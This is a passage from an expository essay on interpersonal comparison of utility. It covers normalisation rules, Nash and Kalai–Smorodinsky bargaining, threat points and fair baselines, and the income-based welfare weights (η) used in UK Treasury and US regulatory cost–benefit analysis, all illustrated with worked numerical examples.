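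Giving everyone an equal say equalises their influence, but it need not measure how much anyone gains. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three claims that someone could make by normalising utilities. People's ranges or variances might really be equal in welfare terms. They might be unequal, but fairness might require us to treat them as equal, for example to stop a utility monster from deciding everything. Or there might be no fact about how they compare, and normalising might just be a fair way to reach agreement. The equal-say arguments clearly bear on the second and third claims, but the three philosophers disagree among themselves about the first. They also mention the objection that a theory can't be treated unfairly. This objection doesn't apply to people, so the argument is stronger when it is about them.

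### Which options should set the scale?

Both rules depend on the list of options, so adding an option that nobody wants can change the group's choice. Suppose someone adds a plan S to P, Q and R, with utilities of 0 for Ann and −12 for Ben. Both prefer P to S. But S stretches Ben's range from 4 to 16, so k falls from 2.5 to 0.625, and Ben loses enough influence that the group now picks P instead of Q. Variance normalisation with equal shares also switches to P, because its k falls to about 0.67.

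Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) recall in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called the zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason. They normalise over the Pareto frontier, the set of lotteries where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. S is not on the frontier, so Ben's range stays at 4 and Q still wins. They derive from six axioms a measure of how far each option falls short of the best one in average rescaled utility. In the original case, Q's total is 1.35 and P's is 1, so P falls short by 0.175 per person.

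This solves the problem with S, but other unchosen options can still change the group's choice. Suppose that instead of S, someone adds a plan T with utilities of 10.5 for Ann and −12 for Ben. T is on the frontier because it is Ann's favourite. It widens Ben's range on the frontier to 16, so k falls to about 0.66 and the group switches from Q to P, even though T itself gets a low total.

Rescaling over only the options now available would keep out imaginary plans, but it would discard information about how much is at stake. Peitler and Schlag borrow a case from the economist David Pearce in which someone must choose between two options for five children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only x and y, each child's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so x wins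 by 4 to 1. If the scale also covers possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies, death is 0 for every child and 1,001 toys is 1. If 1,000 toys is then 0.999 and the cured child gets 1, y wins by 4.996 to 4.

With two options, any statistical normalisation amounts to a majority vote. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every such normalisation can therefore produce the same cycles as majority voting when people apply it separately to each set of options. They prefer a fixed scale based on all the choices a decision-maker might face, weighted by how likely each was before any evidence came in. They admit that this scale is much harder to apply, but reply that they are describing what makes a choice right, not offering a procedure.

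The problem with a broad scale is that it lets wishes that will never come true affect the weights. Suppose Ben has a twin, Bill, with the same preferences over P, Q and R. On a scale where both rate R at 4, Ben rates living on Mars at 2, but Bill dreams of it and rates it at 40. If Mars counts as a possible option, Bill's range is ten times Ben's, so his gains from the real plans get a tenth of the weight of Ben's, even though the twins' preferences over those plans are the same.

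Variance normalisation reduces this effect if Mars has a small share in the average. If Mars has a share of 1 in 1,000 and the three plans split the rest equally, Bill's weight is about 18% lower than Ben's, or about 87% lower if he rates Mars at 400. If Bill could always imagine something better, he would have no best option, and the range rule would give no answer.

Peitler and Schlag recommend rescaling utilities over the available options in bargaining, and over all possible options in public policy, where officials make many linked decisions and need to be consistent. They warn that a planner who can choose a different set of options for each case could justify almost any choice. But someone still has to decide which options count as possible, and that decision affects the weights.

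### Looking for a common unit

Rescaling would be less arbitrary if some change in the world could serve as a measuring stick for everyone, as melting ice does for thermometers. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for such a change. Examples are adding an amount of some good, or moving some probability from one prize to another. They write φₜ(x) for the state of the world x after t units of the change. Zero units must leave x as it was, and adding t units and then s units must have the same effect as adding t + s. The change is a unit for Ann's utility if

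u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible t. Ann's and Ben's utilities are comparable, in this sense, if the same change is a unit for both.

They prove that every smooth utility function has a unit of this kind, and that choosing a unit that suits a person's preferences fixes her utility function except for an added constant. They also find the condition for several people's utility functions to share a unit, which is roughly that in every state, some direction of change raises everyone's utility at a rate of one. They then show that d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem about the plain sum still holds when a planner compares only gains measured in the common unit, which gives those comparisons a stated basis.

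Caradonna and Raines use this framework to trace the differences between rival theories to the units in which they measure utility. They consider lotteries over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes. Suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100. On a scale from 0 (for $0) to 1 (for $100), Ann values $50 at 0.9 and Ben values it at 0.5.

| Change used as the unit | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Ben's weight if Ann's is 1 |
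|---|---|---|---|
| Move 10% probability from $0 to $100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Move 10% probability from $0 to $50 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Move 10% probability from $50 to $100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Treating the change in the top row as equally valuable to both people gives relative utilitarianism. The other two rows give weighted sums of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem, with different weights. Another option is to raise everyone's chances of all the prizes above $0 by the same percentage. Each person's expected utility, measured from the worst prize, then rises by that percentage. Treating equal percentage increases as equal gains leads to the Nash product. Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's preferences are varied enough, the only common units for lotteries are shifts of probability, this proportional change and mixtures of the two.

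They do not claim that their units measure what people feel, and they say that choosing between units requires further economic or ethical considerations. With Ann and Ben's original plans, the choice of unit can change which plan wins. The unit could be each person's gain from moving from some lottery over P and R to Q. If that lottery has a 50% chance of P, the move raises Ann's utility by 1 and Ben's by 1, so k is 1 and P wins. If it has a 40% chance of P, the gains are 2 and 0.6, so k is about 3.3 and Q wins. With a 30% chance, they are 3 and 0.2, so k is 15 and R wins. Every positive k corresponds to some lottery of this kind.

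Sometimes there is no common unit. If only P and R were possible, no change would benefit both Ann and Ben, so none could serve as a unit for both.

Economists often measure a household's utility in money, as the income it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households and two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. Adding up these money measures favours taxing one good, but using a common unit based on equal percentage increases in everything a household consumes favours taxing the other. The richest household has twice the income of each of the others and spends most of it on the good that the money sum would leave untaxed. The money measures also have no common unit in Caradonna and Raines's sense. The example is evidence against this way of adding up money, but it doesn't show that equal percentages are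 the fair alternative.

### Do equal ranges mean equal welfare?

Hausman argued that if utility represents only preferences, the zero-one rule is the only way to compare it between people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this, since variance normalisation is another way. But Hausman also objected that the zero-one rule's comparisons can be wrong about welfare, and this objection applies to variance normalisation too. Suppose a woman has a painful, incurable disease, and her best possible life is only slightly less painful than her worst, while Ben's possible lives range from destitution to great happiness. On the zero-one scale, each gains one unit by moving from worst to best, even though Ben's welfare improves far more.

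Peitler and Schlag's pricing example raises the same issue. A firm sells a product to equal numbers of students and adults. The firm charges students $20 and adults $35 if the law allows separate prices, and charges everyone $30 otherwise. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. For the range rule, each group's best case is getting the product free, and its worst is a price so high that nobody buys.

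| Policy | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total surplus | Sum after range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | **0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50** |
| Single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | **$82,500** | 0.06 + 0.33 = 0.39 |

The range rule favours separate prices because it gives a dollar of surplus to students about six times the weight of a dollar to adults. This seems fair if adults are willing to pay more only because they have more money. But if the product is a medicine and adults will pay more because they are sicker, the rule gives their gains less weight because they need the medicine more. The demand figures are the same in both cases, so a normalisation based on them gives the same weights in both.

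A defender of normalisation can say that the aim was always equal influence. A voter with a lot at stake gets one vote like everyone else, and few people call that unfair. This is a reasonable defence of normalisation as a voting procedure, but anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that the total of the rescaled utilities measures how much good a policy does.

### Who gains by exaggerating?

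Under either rule, people gain nothing by claiming to feel everything ten times as strongly, because the rescaling cancels the exaggeration. This is an advantage over adding up the numbers people report. But people can still gain by misreporting how their options compare. For example, Bill would get more weight by hiding his dream of Mars.

Under the range rule, a person can often gain by moving middling options to one end of the scale. Suppose Cleo joins Ann and Ben. Ann's honest scores for P, Q and R are 1, 0.6 and 0, Ben's are 0, 0.75 and 1, and Cleo's are 1, 0.9 and 0. Q wins with 2.25 to P's 2. If Ann claims that Q is as bad as R, Q's total falls to 1.65 and P, her favorite, wins. When everyone does this, most scores end up at 0 or 1, and the group loses the information about strength of preference that it was trying to use.

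Variance normalisation can make honesty the best strategy, but only under narrow conditions. Suppose Ann is one of very many people, she thinks a tie is equally likely between any two options, and the variance gives every option an equal share. As in the voting argument, the chance that her report changes the choice from B to A is proportional to the gap she reports between them. Her expected benefit from each pair is then proportional to

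(reported gap between A and B) × (true gap between A and B).

The sum of this over all pairs is proportional to the covariance between her reported and true utilities. Because the rule fixes the standard deviation of her report, the covariance is highest when the report is a stretched or shifted copy of her true utilities. Exaggerating one gap would force her to shrink others that matter to her. Under the range rule, she could exaggerate many gaps without shrinking any others, as long as her scores stayed between 0 and 1. Her best report under the same conditions would give 1 to every option she likes more than average and 0 to every option she likes less than average.

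People lose the incentive to be honest under variance normalisation if they know which options are likely to win. In the ten-option case, P beats Q by 3.35 to 2.34 when Ann and Ben are both honest. If Ben knows this, he can pretend to care only about Q by giving 0 to the four other options he likes just as much. His reported σ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, Q's total rises to 3.67, and Q wins. Ann can respond by claiming to care only about P, and the two options then tie at 3.33.

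## Can bargaining set the weights without any comparison?

Rescaling needs a list of options to set each person's scale, and changing the list can change the result. Bargaining theories instead measure utility from the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if bargaining fails. Only the unit of each person's scale is then arbitrary, and John Nash found a rule that selects the same outcome whatever units we choose.

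Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two parties who could both gain by cooperating in more than one way, such as an employer and a union. He wanted to know how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and that they can agree on a lottery as well as on a definite outcome. The solution has to meet four conditions:

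1. Efficiency: no other available agreement is better for both people.
2. Scale invariance: stretching or shifting either person's utilities does not change the agreement.
3. Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the set of possible gains the same, they gain equally.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some of the other agreements become unavailable, the solution stays the same.

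The last condition has the same name as one of Arrow's, but this one is about what happens when the list of possible agreements shrinks. Nash defended it by saying that if two people would settle on one agreement as fair, they should also be willing to rule out some of the others in advance.

He proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the agreement with the highest product of gains:

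(u(Ann) − d(Ann)) × (u(Ben) − d(Ben)),

where d is each person's utility at the disagreement point. Suppose that without a deal Ann and Ben both get 0. The product is then 10 × 0 = 0 for P, 6 × 3 = 18 for Q and 0 × 4 = 0 for R. No lottery has a higher product than Q. An even lottery between P and Q, for example, is worth (8, 1.5), which gives 12. If we multiply Ben's numbers by ten, every product becomes ten times as large and Q still has the highest. Adding 100 to his numbers also raises his disagreement utility by 100, so his gains stay the same.

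Nash's proof relies on this freedom to choose scales. If we divide Ann's numbers by 6 and Ben's by 3, Q becomes (1, 1), P becomes about (1.67, 0) and R about (0, 1.33). In these units, no agreement has a total above 2. If one did, mixing a little of it with Q would give a product above 1, so Q would not have the highest product. Every agreement therefore lies within a larger, symmetrical set, made up of all the ways of sharing up to 2 units between Ann and Ben. In that set, efficiency and symmetry require (1, 1). By condition 4, we can then remove the agreements that aren't available to Ann and Ben, and (1, 1), which is Q, remains the solution.

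### Weights that come out of the solution

Nash's rule uses no weights, but we can work out which weights would lead to the same choice. A small move away from an agreement raises the product of the gains only if one person's gain grows by a larger percentage than the other's shrinks. At Q, one point is a sixth of Ann's gain and a third of Ben's, so one of his points counts for as much as two of hers. A weighted sum also picks Q if each person's weight is one divided by their gain, which is 1/6 for Ann and 1/3 for Ben, so k is 2.

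In Nash's example, two people barter a few belongings. Under the rule, the first person gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the arbitrary scales Nash chose, the first person gains 12 points and the second gains 5, so each of the second person's points has 12/5 = 2.4 times the weight of each of the first person's. This explains why the ball changes hands even though it is worth 2 points to the first person and only 1 to the second.

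For Ann and Ben, any k between 4/3 and 6 gives Q the highest total, but only k = 2 also makes their gains from Q equal. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed that an outcome is acceptable only if some scaling of people's utilities makes it both efficient, meaning that it has the highest total, and equitable, meaning that the gains are shared fairly. For two people, this means equal gains. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, from the same year, he described how to find the scales. We imagine that the players can transfer utility to each other at some exchange rate, and look for a rate at which no transfer is needed.

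| Exchange rate k | Plan with the highest total | Gains in Ann's units (Ann, Ben) | Payment needed for equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 10, 0 | Ann pays 5 |
| 2 | Q | 6, 6 | None |
| 3 | Q | 6, 9 | Ben pays 1.5 |

Shapley showed that Nash's rule is the only one that always passes this test and does not depend on people's scales, as Rachmilevitch (2023) explains in *The Nash bargaining solution*. *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining* reports that the economist Menahem Yaari later called Shapley's two requirements utilitarian and egalitarian.

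Shapley accepted that comparisons between people are usually considered an unsound basis for a theory. In the 1988 reprint of his paper, he calls comparability a "nonbasic, derivative concept", meaning that it enters the theory through the solution. Harsanyi's theorem has the opposite order, since a group starts with fixed weights and applies them to whatever options come up, while Shapley's weights are different for each bargaining problem. Because these weights come from the agreement, they can't justify it. If Ben asks why his points count double, the only answer is that this rate makes his gain from Q equal to Ann's.

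### Equal shares of the best possible gain

Condition 4 is the most disputed of Nash's conditions, partly because it allows a player to end up worse off when the set of possible agreements grows. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives an example in which Nash's rule first assigns two players 0.7 each, then assigns them 0.8 and 0.65 after the set grows.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that replacing condition 4 with monotonicity leads to a different rule. This means that if Ann's best possible gain stays the same, but Ben can now gain at least as much as before whatever Ann gains, then Ben must not end up with less.

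Their rule gives both people the same share of their best possible gain, and makes that share as large as possible. Ann could gain at most 10 and Ben at most 4. Q gives Ann 60% of her best gain and Ben 75% of his. To equalise these shares, the rule picks a lottery with about an 87% chance of Q and a 13% chance of P. On average, this lottery gives Ann 6.52 and Ben 2.61, about 65% of each person's best possible gain. Stretching either person's scale doesn't change the result, because it multiplies their gain and their best possible gain by the same factor.

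According to *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, both rules satisfy scale invariance, symmetry and a weak form of efficiency. Nash's is the only rule that also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that also satisfies monotonicity. Someone who refuses to compare utilities therefore still has to choose between the two rules. Two AI systems negotiating for different people could disagree about which rule is fair.

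In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) points out that Nash's conditions also give different answers depending on whether people describe an agreement as a gain over no deal or as a sacrifice from their ideal. He looks for a solution that is the same from both perspectives. If we scale each person's utility from 0 for no deal to 1 for their best possible gain, this solution has to lie between the agreement with the highest total utility and the one with equal gains. For Ann and Ben, it must be either Q, the lottery chosen by Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, or a lottery between those two.

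### What happens without a deal

So far, both Ann and Ben would get 0 without a deal. Suppose instead that Ann would get 6 and Ben would still get 0. Q now gives Ann no gain, so the product of their gains is 0. An even lottery between P and Q is worth (8, 1.5), a gain of 2 for Ann and 1.5 for Ben. The product is 3, the highest possible, so Nash's rule picks this lottery. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule picks it too. The implied k falls from 2 to 2/1.5, or 4/3.

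Ann's and Ben's preferences over P, Q and R have not changed. Ben's points count for less only because Ann needs a deal less. When someone's position without a deal improves, she gains less from any given agreement, and each of her points counts for more.

This makes sense if Ann can walk away, since she would never sign an agreement that left her below 6. But when an official imposes a decision on both of them, such as a tax or a quarantine, neither can walk away, so the official needs some other reason to favour whoever would have done better without it.

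Threats make the problem worse. Nash's 1950 paper excluded them by assuming that neither person can affect the other without consent. Suppose Ann can leave Ben 7.5 points below zero if he refuses to cooperate, without losing anything herself. The disagreement point is then (0, −7.5), and the product of their gains over that point is 10 × 7.5 = 75 for P and 6 × 10.5 = 63 for Q. Nash's rule picks P, which gives Ben what he would have had if Ann had left him alone. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule picks a lottery with about a 53% chance of Q and a 47% chance of P, worth (7.89, 1.58), so the threat still lowers Ben's payoff, but by less than under Nash's rule.

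Threats are less effective when carrying them out would also hurt the party making them. If Ann would lose 8 points by punishing Ben, the disagreement point would be (−8, −7.5) and Nash's rule would pick Q again. Shapley suggested that a theory should perhaps discount such threats, and noted that Harsanyi had found a way to include them in the calculation. But discounting them doesn't address threats that would do little harm to the party making them, and a powerful party may have many of those.

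John Rawls objected to distributing goods according to "threat advantage". He wrote that the conditions for a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in a society over time (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). If Ben's grandparents lost their land to Ann's, Ann will probably have more to fall back on if there is no deal, and both rules will give her more as a result.

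### Choosing a fairer baseline

Some people have tried to keep the mathematics of bargaining but replace the disagreement point with a fairer baseline. The philosopher David Gauthier, for example, excluded from his baseline whatever people had gained through predation and coercion. This removes Ann's threat, but someone then has to decide which of her advantages she got by coercion. If her income of 6 comes from land that changed hands three generations ago, people will disagree about whether to count it.

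Equal division is another possible baseline when the parties are sharing a resource. It requires no history, but the resource must be divisible, so it doesn't apply to P, Q and R, which are not shares of anything. It also treats equal amounts as a fair starting point, which is doubtful if Ben needs twice as much medicine as Ann.

A third baseline, which works for any set of options, is the expected result of letting a randomly chosen person decide. Ann would choose P and Ben would choose R, so a fair draw between them gives a baseline of (5, 2). Nash's rule then picks a lottery with about a 96% chance of Q and a 4% chance of P. Ann's power to punish Ben no longer matters, unless punishing him is part of her favourite option.

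Suppose another plan gives Ann 10.1 and Ben −100. Ann slightly prefers it to P, so she would choose it if she won the draw. The baseline becomes (5.05, −48), and Nash's rule now picks P because Ben has so much to lose from the draw. Ann would therefore benefit from having, or pretending to have, a cruel preference.

None of these baselines requires anyone to judge whether Ann or Ben feels more strongly, but each requires a judgement about what Ann and Ben are entitled to before the bargaining starts. This judgement can decide the result. With the original plans and Nash's rule, a baseline of (0, 0) leads to Q, (0, −7.5) leads to P and (−24, 0) leads to R. An official who can choose the baseline can therefore get whichever plan she wants without mentioning welfare weights. Bargaining theory is still useful when people already agree on the baseline, for example because a contract or a law sets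 it.

### Is there a case for the product outside bargaining?

Some people defend maximising the product as an ethical rule for any group decision, whether or not the members could bargain. They begin with Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being Ann or Ben. If she maximises her average utility, she needs a common unit. If she maximises the lower of the two utilities, she also needs a zero point for each person. Either way, a badly chosen scale can make Ben a utility monster.

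She can do without a common unit by maximising the product of the two gains, or equivalently their average logarithm. Doubling Ben's scale doubles the product for every option, so the order of the options stays the same. By Shapley's result, there is also a scale on which the option she picks has both the highest total and equal gains. Someone drawn to both utilitarianism and equality, who has zero points but no common unit, could therefore see the product as a natural compromise.

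The compromise appeals only to someone who has no view about the right scale. A utilitarian with good evidence that k is about 1 wants P. She would agree with an egalitarian if k were 2, but that gives her no reason to change her mind. Suppose a clinic has one dose of a drug that would cure Ann's headache or save Ben's life. Each cares only about their own health, and neither gets the dose unless they make a deal. If Ann gets it with probability p, the product of their gains is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is highest at 1/2. Nash's rule therefore requires a coin toss, and so does Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Someone who believed that all comparisons between people were meaningless would have to accept this. But we can be almost certain that Ben would gain more from the dose than Ann, and scale invariance prevents us from using that knowledge.

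The argument also assumes an equal chance of being each person. If Ann's chance is twice Ben's, her gain counts twice in the product, and the rule becomes a weighted Nash solution of the kind that *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) describes. From a baseline of (0, 0), it picks a lottery with about an 83% chance of Q and a 17% chance of P. So the product rule also needs weights, and assuming symmetry makes them equal.

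Nash accepted that a fair bargain might use chance to decide who gains. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to such a coin toss even when two people have equally strong claims. As in Diamond's hospital case, an arbitrator who maximises expected utility can't strictly prefer the toss to both of its results, yet Nash's rule requires her to. Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. This is weak support for the objection, since many of those disputes are about who is right under a contract, not how to share a gain.

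Peitler accepts that a public coin toss can be better if people care about the procedure, and that a toss can stop a biased arbitrator from favouring her friends. He therefore asks whether a secret toss by an unbiased arbitrator would have any value. Someone who agrees with Diamond will say it would, and can treat the coin toss as a reason to prefer Nash's rule.

Peitler's own solution is to scale each person's utility from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at their best agreement that everyone would accept, then add the results. For Ann and Ben, this gives k = 2.5 if both would get 0 without a deal, and k = 4/3 if Ann would get 6 instead. This is the range rule with a different lowest point, so it satisfies expected utility for any given problem, but its weights still depend on bargaining power.

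### Splitting a dollar

Normalising and bargaining give different results when Ann and Ben have a dollar to share and lose it if they can't agree. If each person's utility rises in a straight line with money, range normalisation gives a full dollar the value 1 for both. Every split then has a total utility of 1, so giving Ann the whole dollar is just as good as giving her half. Variance normalisation also leaves every split tied if it treats their shares symmetrically. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both give each person 50 cents, because they depend on each person's gain as well as the total.

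Now suppose Ben is cautious about gambling with money, so his utility is the square root of his share, while Ann's is still linear in hers.

| Rule | Ann's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| Range normalisation | 75 cents | 25 cents |
| Nash | 67 cents | 33 cents |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 62 cents | 38 cents |

All three rules give the cautious person less. Ben's first 25 cents take him halfway up his utility scale, so the rest of the dollar adds relatively little. This is a strange reason to give him less money, especially if he is cautious because he is poor.

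For two people, Nash's split lies between the split with the highest total utility and the one with equal utilities. Rachmilevitch attributes this result to a 1982 paper by Cao, and gives an example showing that a similar result fails for three people. Suppose the whole dollar is worth 12 to Ann, 6 to Ben and 1 to Cleo on a common scale, and their utilities are very nearly straight lines. Maximizing the total gives almost everything to Ann and almost nothing to Ben, while equalizing utilities gives each person a utility of about 0.8. Nash's rule gives each person a third of the dollar, which is worth 2 to Ben, more than he gets under either of the other rules.

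If Ann can destroy $20 of Ben's money when they fail to agree, and both utilities are again linear in money, Nash's rule gives her the whole dollar and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives her about 95 cents. Normalisation does not necessarily protect Ben, because if "Ben loses $20" counts as one of the options, his range is $21 and Ann's is $1, so the range rule also gives her the whole dollar. An official can prevent this by leaving the threat off the list of options, but the official could equally protect Ben under the bargaining rules by leaving the threat out of the disagreement point.

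## How do governments and economists put numbers on welfare weights?

Governments can't bargain with everyone affected by a road or a tax, so they usually measure gains and losses in money. Cost–benefit analysis, the standard method, values a person's gain at the most she would pay for it and her loss at the compensation she would need. Officials then add up the amounts. Adding them without weights still involves comparing people, because it treats a pound as equally valuable whoever receives it.

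Suppose a new road would save time for drivers with incomes of £60,000, who value this at £12 million. It would also bring noise to tenants with incomes of £15,000, who would need £10 million to make up for it. If every pound counts equally, the road's benefits exceed its costs by £2 million, so it passes a cost-benefit test. But if everyone's utility is the logarithm of their income, an extra pound adds four times as much to a tenant's utility as to a driver's. Counting pounds equally therefore gives a unit of a driver's utility four times the weight of a unit of a tenant's.

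The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks defended unweighted sums in 1939. They called a change efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, and they treated distribution as a separate question. Manski recounts that the economist Anthony Atkinson later called such devices "avoidance strategies". If the drivers actually paid the tenants £11 million, both groups would gain and nobody would need weights, but usually the drivers pay nothing. A defender of unweighted sums can reply that taxes and benefits are a cheaper way to help poor people than rejecting useful roads. This is a good reply if the government does make up the tenants' losses that way, which an official can check.

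### Deriving the weight from income

The standard weight assumes that everyone gets utility from money in the same way. It uses one number, η (eta), for how fast the value of extra money falls. If a person's income rises by 1%, the value to her of one more pound falls by about η%. The value of an extra pound at income y is then proportional to 1/y^η. Dividing this by its value at a reference income m, such as the national median, gives

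weight = (m / y)^η.

| Person's income | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the reference | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Half the reference | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| The reference income | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the reference | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Setting η to 0 gives an unweighted sum. With η = 1.3, the drivers' £12 million counts as about £4.9 million and the tenants' £10 million as about £24.6 million, so the road fails. It fails for any η above about 0.13, so the official doesn't need a precise estimate of η. Choosing a different reference income multiplies every weight by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of projects.

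This formula relies on the inference from one person's gains to another's that Robbins rejected. It also gives everyone with the same income the same weight, so someone with an expensive disability gets no more weight than a healthy person with few needs.

### Estimating η

Economists have estimated η from several kinds of behaviour, including buying insurance and saving. If a woman with £40,000 faces a 10% chance of losing half of it, her average loss is £2,000. She would pay up to about £2,680 for full cover if η is 1, and about £3,640 if η is 2. A person with a higher η also prefers steadier spending, so she postpones less of it to earn interest. If the interest rate is 4% and she discounts the future at 1% a year, her spending grows by about 3% a year when η is 1 and by 1.5% when η is 2.

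Tax schedules can also provide an estimate, if we assume that the legislature wants every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. For someone with income y who pays tax T, this means that u(y) − u(y − T) is the same at every income. Differentiating and using the formula for the value of an extra pound gives

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

With a marginal rate of 40% and an average rate of 30%, η is about 1.43. If everyone paid the same percentage of their income, the two rates would be equal and η would be 1.

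*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the UK Treasury, compares British estimates from these methods with others.

| Evidence | What it measures most directly | η |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction at different incomes | How reported wellbeing rises with income | 1.3 |
| Current income tax schedule | A political choice about who pays | 1.5 |
| National saving and interest rates | Willingness to move spending between years | 1.6 |
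| Insurance purchases | Dislike of risk | 2.2 |

The estimates differ partly because each method measures something different. Someone may buy a lot of insurance because she hates uncertainty, even if extra money would do her as much good as it would do her neighbour. Borrowing limits affect saving, and lobbying and fear of tax avoidance affect tax schedules. The life satisfaction estimate comes closest to measuring how the value of extra money falls as people get richer, but it relies on people using wellbeing scales in similar ways.

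Freeman and Groom found no statistically significant difference between the methods' estimates, so the methods may all measure one number. Pooling the estimates gives 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.44 to 1.61. But failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that dislike of risk and the falling value of extra money as people get richer are the same thing. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 instead, giving more weight to social choices, wellbeing data and expert judgement. In one survey of economists, the mean recommendation was about 1.35 and the median was 1.

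The choice of η makes only a moderate difference for people near the median income. At half the reference income, the weight is 2.4 if η is 1.25 and 4.6 if η is 2.2. At a tenth of the reference income, the same values of η give weights of about 18 and 158.

### Is it the value of money or priority for the poor?

Income-based weights can mix the conversion rate and the ethical priority that we separated earlier. If a person earns half the median income, an official who sets η at 1 and adds 25% because the person is worse off gives them a weight of 2.5. A colleague who sets η at 1.3 and adds nothing gives them a weight of about 2.46.

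The methods above do not all measure the same thing. Life-satisfaction data can only measure how much good the money does. A tax schedule may also reflect the view that the worst-off have a stronger claim, which might partly explain why the tax estimate is higher, though the gap is too small to be strong evidence. An official who takes η from tax schedules and then adds a separate priority for the poor may therefore be counting that priority twice.

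### What British officials do

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) is the UK government's guidance on assessing spending and regulation. It tells officials to calculate a group's weight as

(national median income / group's median income)^1.3.

They must first adjust incomes for household size and composition, because a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four. They must also present the weighted results next to the unweighted ones. The Treasury describes 1.3 as an estimate, based on international evidence, of how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises, so officially it includes no extra priority for the poor beyond that.

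Weighting a group by its median income can understate the benefit to its poorest members. Suppose three people have incomes of £10,000, £30,000 and £50,000, and each receives £100. If the national median is also £30,000, the group's weight is 1 and the benefit counts as £300. Weighting each person separately gives about £569, mostly because the poorest person has a weight of about 4.2.

The Treasury uses a different η when it compares people at different times. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will be worth less to them, and this is one reason for discounting future benefits. In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), η is 1.0, although the same document cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The annual discount rate is

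0.5% for impatience + 1% for catastrophic risk + (1.0 × 2% growth) = 3.5%.

If η were 1.3, the discount rate would be 4.1%, and a benefit of £1,000 in 30 years would be worth about £300 today instead of £356. The Treasury therefore assumes that the value of extra money falls faster as income rises when it compares rich and poor households than when it compares the present with a richer future.

In June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both purposes. They gave 1 to 1.5 as the plausible range for each, and described using the same value as a simplification, because dislike of inequality between people could differ from dislike of inequality between periods. Under their terms of reference, the Treasury could accept or reject the recommendation.

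They also found a mismatch that would remain even if the weights and the discount rate used the same η. The weights compare people's incomes with the median, while the discount rate follows growth in average consumption. If the average grows by 1.5% a year and the median by only 1%, using η = 1.25 throughout would undervalue a weighted benefit 30 years from now by about 17%. Freeman and Groom cite evidence that British median growth has lagged behind average growth for about three decades.

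Officials rarely use the weights. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* examined 907 cost–benefit analyses produced in the United States, the UK and the European Union between 2016 and 2020. Five, all British, used distributional weights, mainly for policies that transferred income.

### The American revision and its reversal

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' regulatory analysis in Circular A-4. OMB revised the 2003 version in November 2023. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* that the revision gave agencies new options, including weights based on how much extra income is worth to people.

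The revised Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024. That year the Food and Drug Administration produced the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to one of the people who worked on it, in *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025). *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, so agencies had the new option for less than a year.

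Some economists had opposed the revision from the start. Kenkel objected that the draft no longer described standard cost–benefit analysis, which measures efficiency. Other commenters praised it for following current research. *What OIRA peer reviewers advised regarding notable proposed updates to Circular A-4* (2025) concludes that most of the nine official reviewers considered the draft's changes to distributional analysis ill-advised.

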